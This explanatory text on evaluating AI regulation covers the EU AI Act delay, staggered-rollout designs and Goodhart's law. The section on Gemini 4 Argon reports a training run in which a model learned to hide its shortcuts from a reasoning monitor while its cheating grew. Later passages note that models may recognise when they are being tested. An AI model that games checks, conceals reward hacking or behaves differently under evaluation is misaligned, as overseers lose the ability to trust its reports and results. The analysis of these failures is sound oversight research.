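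Consumer and rights groups had the opposite complaint. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay and the weaker training duty. Civil society groups opposed a proposal to stop registering systems that providers themselves judge not to be high-risk. The EU's data protection authorities also opposed that change, although they supported the general aim of making the act easier to apply.

Legal scholars also disagreed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly bought time. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, argues that the wider digital package makes substantive changes without a proper assessment, which could expose them to legal challenge. It calls the savings estimate an "overly simplistic, one-sided calculation".

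Few of these positions are based on measurements of what the high-risk duties would have done. The estimate counts the costs that companies avoid, which are fairly easy to add up, but leaves out harms that nobody has counted. A better estimate could still support the delay, but the Commission can't show that it would.

The new dates could help researchers, however, because between December 2027 and August 2028 stand-alone systems will be under the high-risk duties while systems inside products will not. An evaluator could compare how error rates change in the two groups over those eight months. This would be a weak test, because error rates in medical devices may not follow the same trend as those in hiring software. Comparing countries might be a better test if some start enforcing the rules later than others.

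### Staggered start dates

The United States offers more variation because states pass similar laws in different years. Google's 2018 purge could be mistaken for an effect of the GDPR because the law began everywhere at once. If ten states introduce a law in five different years, another cause would have to reach those states in the same order to produce the same pattern.

Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, used this approach on election laws. Between 2019 and 2025, 26 states banned deceptive AI-generated content in campaigns or required labels on it. The researchers ran detection software on the websites, emails and X posts of candidates for office from 2023 to 2025. They then estimated an equation of this form:

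AI content = state effect + year effect + β × (1 if the law is in force, otherwise 0) + other factors

The state effect captures lasting differences between states, and the year effect captures changes that happened everywhere. The remaining term, β, is the estimated effect of the law. With two places and two years, β equals the −2 points in the earlier example.

Across all offices, β was close to zero. Candidates for federal office used slightly less AI content where a law was in force, but those for state and local office showed no detectable difference. Testing three groups separately gives about a 14 percent chance that at least one shows an effect by luck, so the federal result is only suggestive. In another of the study's models, which relied partly on differences between states, candidates under a ban used about 15 percent more AI content than those without a law. Other differences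 between the states are a likelier explanation for this than the bans backfiring.

Gueorguieva and colleagues say that their results don't show that the laws changed behaviour, and offer them as a baseline for later elections. Their measure also has a validity problem, because it covers all detectable AI content, including routine biographies, while the laws target deceptive material, mostly in the last few months before a vote. A law could stop every deceptive video without changing that measure much.

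The standard equation can mislead when a law's effect grows over time. Suppose three states each have six serious incidents per million uses, and a law prevents one of these in its first year and two in its second.

| Incidents per million uses | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, law begins in 2027 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| State B, law begins in 2028 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| State C, no law | 6 | 6 | 6 |

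Between 2027 and 2028, the rate falls by one in both A and B. An evaluator who uses A as the comparison for B would conclude that B's law had no effect. Comparing B with C correctly shows a fall of one. The standard equation mixes both kinds of comparison, so researchers should limit the comparison group to states where the law has not yet begun.

They can also test how easily chance would produce their result. If one of 20 states has a law, they can pretend in turn that each of the other 19 had passed it and calculate an effect for each. If the real effect is the largest of the 20, chance alone would produce that ranking about one time in 20. If five of the imaginary laws appear to have larger effects, the real effect does not stand out from ordinary variation.

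Studies with sound designs can still produce results that are hard to reconcile. Aghion and colleagues mention three studies that used the fact that US states adopted laws on dismissing workers at different times. One found more innovation, another found improvements in how companies make things, and the third found falls in productivity and employment. The studies measured different outcomes, so all three could be right, but a politician could cite only the one that suited their position.

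Comparing states whose laws take effect on different dates works poorly for laws on the largest AI developers, such as California's and New York's, because the same few companies sell the same models in every state. If California's law makes a model safer, Texans get the safer model too, so a comparison between the two states would show no effect. The method works better for laws that bind local users of AI, such as employers, hospitals and benefits offices.

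A government can make the comparison much stronger by choosing the start dates at random. Suppose it wants 200 benefits offices to begin outside audits over two years but has enough auditors for only 100 in the first year. If it draws lots, the two groups should differ only by chance, and the evaluator no longer has to assume that results at volunteers and latecomers would have changed in the same way without audits. Drawing lots doesn't slow the rollout, because the shortage of auditors already means half the offices must wait.

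### What to measure beforehand

All these designs need data from before the policy. For the AI Act's high-risk duties, governments have until December 2027 to collect at least four things:

- Error rates among the people whom AI systems judge, by group, based on blind rechecks of a random sample. A sample of decisions that staff make without AI would show whether the systems are better or worse than what they replaced.
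- The number of high-risk systems in use and the number of decisions they make, so that evaluators can calculate rates.
- Companies' spending on compliance, and the date when they began to prepare. Many will have started before August 2026, when they still expected the original deadline.
- Product launches and withdrawals each quarter, with the reason for each withdrawal. That record would have settled much of the dispute over Google's purge.

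Evaluators need the same figures for a comparison group that the duties don't cover, such as similar systems in a country outside the EU. They also need at least three readings before the duties start, because two give only one change, which isn't enough to show whether the groups were already moving apart. Quarterly readings from early 2027 would provide four.

Rechecking 4,000 decisions in each of the EU's 27 countries would cost about €4 million. At an hour per decision, it would take about 108,000 hours, or around 65 people working for a year at €60,000 each. The lowest estimate of what companies save from the delay is €68 million.

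## When indicators are gamed

Once companies know which figures will be used to judge a policy, they have a reason to improve those figures, and the cheapest way to do so may not involve better results. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a discussion of British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once officials use them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the version people now quote, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. The social scientist Donald Campbell arguably made the point before Goodhart, warning that the more officials rely on a social indicator, the more people will corrupt it.

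### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a measure can fail when it is used as a target: selection on noise, extreme values, a mistaken causal link and deliberate manipulation. They often occur together, but only manipulation requires bad faith.

Any score is partly luck, so the highest score tends to overstate a model's true ability. Suppose a ministry tests ten equally good AI models and buys the one that scores highest. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner will on average score 4.6 points above its true ability. The ministry can correct for this by moving every score towards the average. If half the variation between models' scores is luck, a model that scores 10 points above average is probably only about 5 points better. *Embedded Agency* (2019),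 a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes this as the easiest of the four problems to overcome.

Correcting for multiple attempts doesn't work if a company hides how many it made. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few favoured companies could privately test many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best one. With the same random error, a company that tried ten equally good variants would appear, on average, 4.6 points better than an equally good rival that submitted one.

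A relationship that holds in an indicator's normal range may break down at extreme values. Canada's target of 60 percent business adoption of AI is an example. The 12 percent of businesses that already use AI mostly chose it because it suited them, so their gains are a poor guide to what other businesses would gain. If 78 percent of non-users see no benefit in AI, as the Canadian survey found, then only about 31 percent of all businesses use it or see a benefit in it. To meet the target, the government would have to get nearly half of the adopters from businesses that now see no benefit.

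The damage from gaming an indicator depends on how far the measure can diverge from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that harm is more likely when very large gaps between measure and goal are not too rare, because the highest scores then come mostly from the gap. In Canada, the weak case would be businesses signing up for a free tool and ignoring it, and the strong case would be businesses reorganising around a tool that makes them slower.

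Officials can draw the wrong conclusion from accurate data if they mistake a correlation for a cause. Suppose that benefits offices where caseworkers overturn 10 percent of an AI system's recommendations wrongly refuse fewer people than offices where they overturn 2 percent, because the first group has more experienced staff. If the ministry then requires every office to overturn 10 percent, inexperienced caseworkers will have to overturn another 8 percent of recommendations, including many that were right. Experience led staff in the first group to overturn more recommendations and make better decisions, and a quota doesn't give other staff that experience.

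Company rules on AI use provide the best evidence of deliberate manipulation. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* reports that Amazon wanted more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI each week and ranked staff by the tokens they used. Some employees had AI agents do unnecessary work to use more tokens. Meta had a similar leaderboard, with titles such as "Cache Wizard", until it was taken down, according to The Week's *Tokenmaxxing*.

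In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured gaming at a large medical device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many employees stopped at almost exactly 200, and 31 percent of the queries were repeated or unrelated to work. The company later revised the scheme and halved the target, starting at different times in different branches, so the researchers could compare branches as in the studies of state laws. Queries fell by 30 percent, and repeated or unrelated queries made up about 90 percent of the fall. If they were still 31 percent of the total just before the change, nearly nine tenths of them disappeared. The change in useful queries was too small to distinguish from zero.

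The sales staff's monthly sales rose by 7 percent. That is a large gain to get from dropping pointless queries alone, so other parts of the revised scheme may have helped. The mandate also had some success, since many more employees tried the assistant for the first time after it began. Gong and colleagues note that some gaming may be tolerable if it gets people past the effort of learning a new tool. A government that wants businesses to try AI could likewise tolerate some gaming for a year or so, provided it doesn't report the resulting figures as productivity.

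### An accident at Google

A model can also game an indicator without any employee intending it. Google's account of its safety work on Gemini 4 Argon, introduced in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), includes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, language about shortcuts became 61 percent rarer in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

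If the 26 percent increase applies to the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who monitored only the model's wording would have seen an improvement while concealed cheating more than quadrupled.

There is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused this. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts were about as frequent at the end as at the beginning. Still, it was one small run, and Google did not use it for any released model.

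*Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes Google as saying that it avoids training against its monitors for this reason. The company gives up a convenient way to correct bad behaviour to keep a reliable way to detect it. A regulator has a similar choice. If it fines companies for each shortcut that appears in a model's reasoning, they will have a reason to train models not to mention shortcuts. It would do better to penalise the shortcuts that inspectors find in the work itself and require companies to preserve the reasoning.

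### The measurement trap

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that such failures are built into the way people oversee AI. Developers organise their work around benchmarks and audits, so the tests shape the models they are supposed to assess. Some of this is accidental, as when OpenAI disclosed that several standard benchmarks had ended up in GPT-4's training data.

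Gasser and colleagues compare the danger to the 2015 Volkswagen scandal. Volkswagen's engineers had written software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. An AI company could deliberately do the same, but a model may also learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon is much more aware than earlier Gemini models that it is being evaluated, though it is unclear how much this affects its results.

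A finished model normally learns nothing from a regulator's test, so the claim that models adapt while being evaluated is overstated. Adaptation happens when the developer trains the next version on similar tasks or releases whichever version scores best. Both are company decisions, and a regulator can ask to see the records.

Gasser and colleagues consider it necessary to replace each worn-out test with a harder one, but they argue that this treats every failure as a problem with a single test. They propose "oversight as inquiry", in which an oversight body's main job is to check whether the measures still work. The body would use several measures that limit one another instead of a single score. When a measure stopped working, it would investigate why, because the failure shows how developers respond to oversight. For a platform judged by user engagement, reviewers would ask who is being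 harmed, what would count as evidence of failure and who may raise the question. Gasser and colleagues acknowledge that no existing AI governance institution can work this way yet.

### Whether inquiry can produce a verdict

A judge deciding whether a company broke a law needs a rule the company could have known beforehand, and has to reach a decision even if the inquiry is still going on. A question such as "who is being harmed?" does not provide that rule or a way to settle the case. A company fined under a measure that inspectors had revised after seeing its results would have a strong case on appeal. Legislators have more freedom because they can act on a general judgment, but they still have to vote on a text.

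One solution is to write the duties as procedures, which courts are used to reviewing. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical devices that use AI is a model. The plan a developer submits lists in advance which changes it will make to the device and how it will validate each one, so a court could check whether the developer followed it. But a company can follow every step without protecting anybody, and New York City's hiring law shows how little a published audit can prove.

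Setting a fixed term for each measure seems more promising. For example, a limit on serious incidents could bind companies as written for two years while a separate body studies whether it still tracks harm. Courts would apply the limit in force at the time, and the legislature would receive the body's findings before renewing or changing it.

Gasser and colleagues want every major evaluation framework to carry such an expiry date. But the replacement may not be ready in time, and a company that dislikes the rule would gain from the delay. Until the replacement is ready, a legislature could keep counting bad results on the old test against a company but stop accepting good results as evidence of safety. Companies game tests to get good results, so a bad one is still informative.

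### Defences and their costs

Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, recommends imagining how people could game a measure before adopting it. Officials can then pair the measure with a second one that gets worse if people game the first in those ways.

| Indicator | Cheap way to improve it | Paired indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses using AI | Count everyone who has tried a chatbot | Share still using the tool a year later |
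| Serious incidents per million uses | Report fewer of them | Share of incidents known from journalists and whistleblowers that are missing from official reports |
| Impact ratio in hiring | Leave applicants' sex or race unrecorded | Share of applicants whose sex or race is unknown |
| Time to shut down a model | Rehearse the drill | Time in a drill without warning |
| Shortcuts that a model mentions | Penalise the mentions | Shortcuts that inspectors find in its solutions |

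Pairing each measure with a second one roughly doubles the work of collecting data, and the second measure can be gamed too. Pairing also fails if the same trick improves both measures. Manheim's example is that testing pupils in more subjects does not stop them cheating in exams. Similarly, adding safety tests does not prevent safetywashing, because a larger model can score better on several tests at once.

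Undisclosed tests prevent companies from preparing for particular questions. But a company that runs the model on its own servers can read the questions as they arrive, so the tests become less secret with use. Secrecy also makes it hard for a company to challenge a bad result and for the public to judge a good one, a problem the White House's hidden testing framework already has. Manheim notes that public authorities face a higher burden of fairness than private firms. A reasonable compromise is to follow exam boards, which publish the syllabus in advance and the questions only after the exam. Even so, a model that recognises when it is being tested can behave well on questions that nobody has seen.

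A government could also publish twelve indicators and draw lots at the end of the year to decide which four count. Companies would know the rules but not which four indicators to concentrate on. However, a company might do well on eight indicators and be judged on the other four, and it would have some grounds for calling that unfair.

Independent data collection removes the company's control over its own figures. Gasser and colleagues give the example of the Hubble Space Telescope, which sent back blurred pictures in 1990 because the instruments used to verify its mirror were badly calibrated and nobody had made an effective independent check. The main difficulties are funding and access, and evaluators can develop interests of their own, particularly if the companies choose and pay them. Gasser and colleagues therefore want several evaluators with different incentives.

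Inspecting a random sample of companies costs less than inspecting all of them. Suppose a company saves €2 million by hiding incidents, the regulator inspects one company in ten each year, and an inspection uncovers the concealment 80 percent of the time. The chance of getting caught is 8 percent, so the fine must exceed €25 million to make concealment unprofitable. Fines that large are hard to impose on small firms, so the regulator would need to inspect them more often. So few companies develop the most advanced models that a regulator could inspect them all, choosing the dates and records at random.

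Replacing a test on a schedule keeps companies from learning it too well, but it interrupts the series of figures that evaluators need to judge a policy. Evaluators can repair the break by running both tests for a year, as they can when the definition of an incident changes. If a model's cheating rate is 5 percent on the old test and 12 percent on the new one, a rate of 9 percent on the new test the following year is an improvement. Without the overlap, it would look like a rise from 5 percent.

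Manheim also suggests asking for a fixed standard instead of the highest possible figure, which reduces the reward for extreme behaviour. But employees at the medical device company gamed a fixed standard until the company lowered it. Manheim adds that sometimes the best choice is to attach no rewards to a measure.

### How gaming shows in the data

The easiest sign of gaming to spot is a cluster of results just above a target. Suppose the target is 200 queries a month, and 150 employees send 180 to 199, 900 send 200 to 219, and 250 send 220 to 239. A smooth distribution would have about 200 people in the middle group, so the target probably accounts for the other 700. This alone doesn't prove gaming, because someone who would have stopped at 190 may have asked ten more questions that were useful. Gong and colleagues could tell gaming from useful queries only because they also examined what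 the queries were about.

A sudden improvement when the stakes rise is also suspicious, especially if an independent measure stays the same. If offices report that their error rate fell from 4 to 2 percent in the quarter when fines began, while blind rechecks still find 4 percent, the offices have probably changed their reporting rather than their decisions.

Gasser and colleagues list several warning signs of gaming in tests of AI models: scores suddenly reach the maximum, the best models become hard to tell apart, or gains on the test bring no gains in practice. The first two also happen when models have mastered the task. An evaluator can find out which has happened by writing a new test of equal difficulty. It can confirm that the difficulty is equal by checking that models trained before either test existed score about the same on both. If one company's model scores 92 on the public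 test and 74 on the new one, while a rival's scores 85 and 83, the first company's lead came mostly from familiarity with the public test.

Small drops in score need more careful interpretation, because the winner among ten equally good models should lose about 4.6 points on a second test through luck alone. A regulator that treated a drop of that size as evidence of cheating would be punishing companies for having come first.
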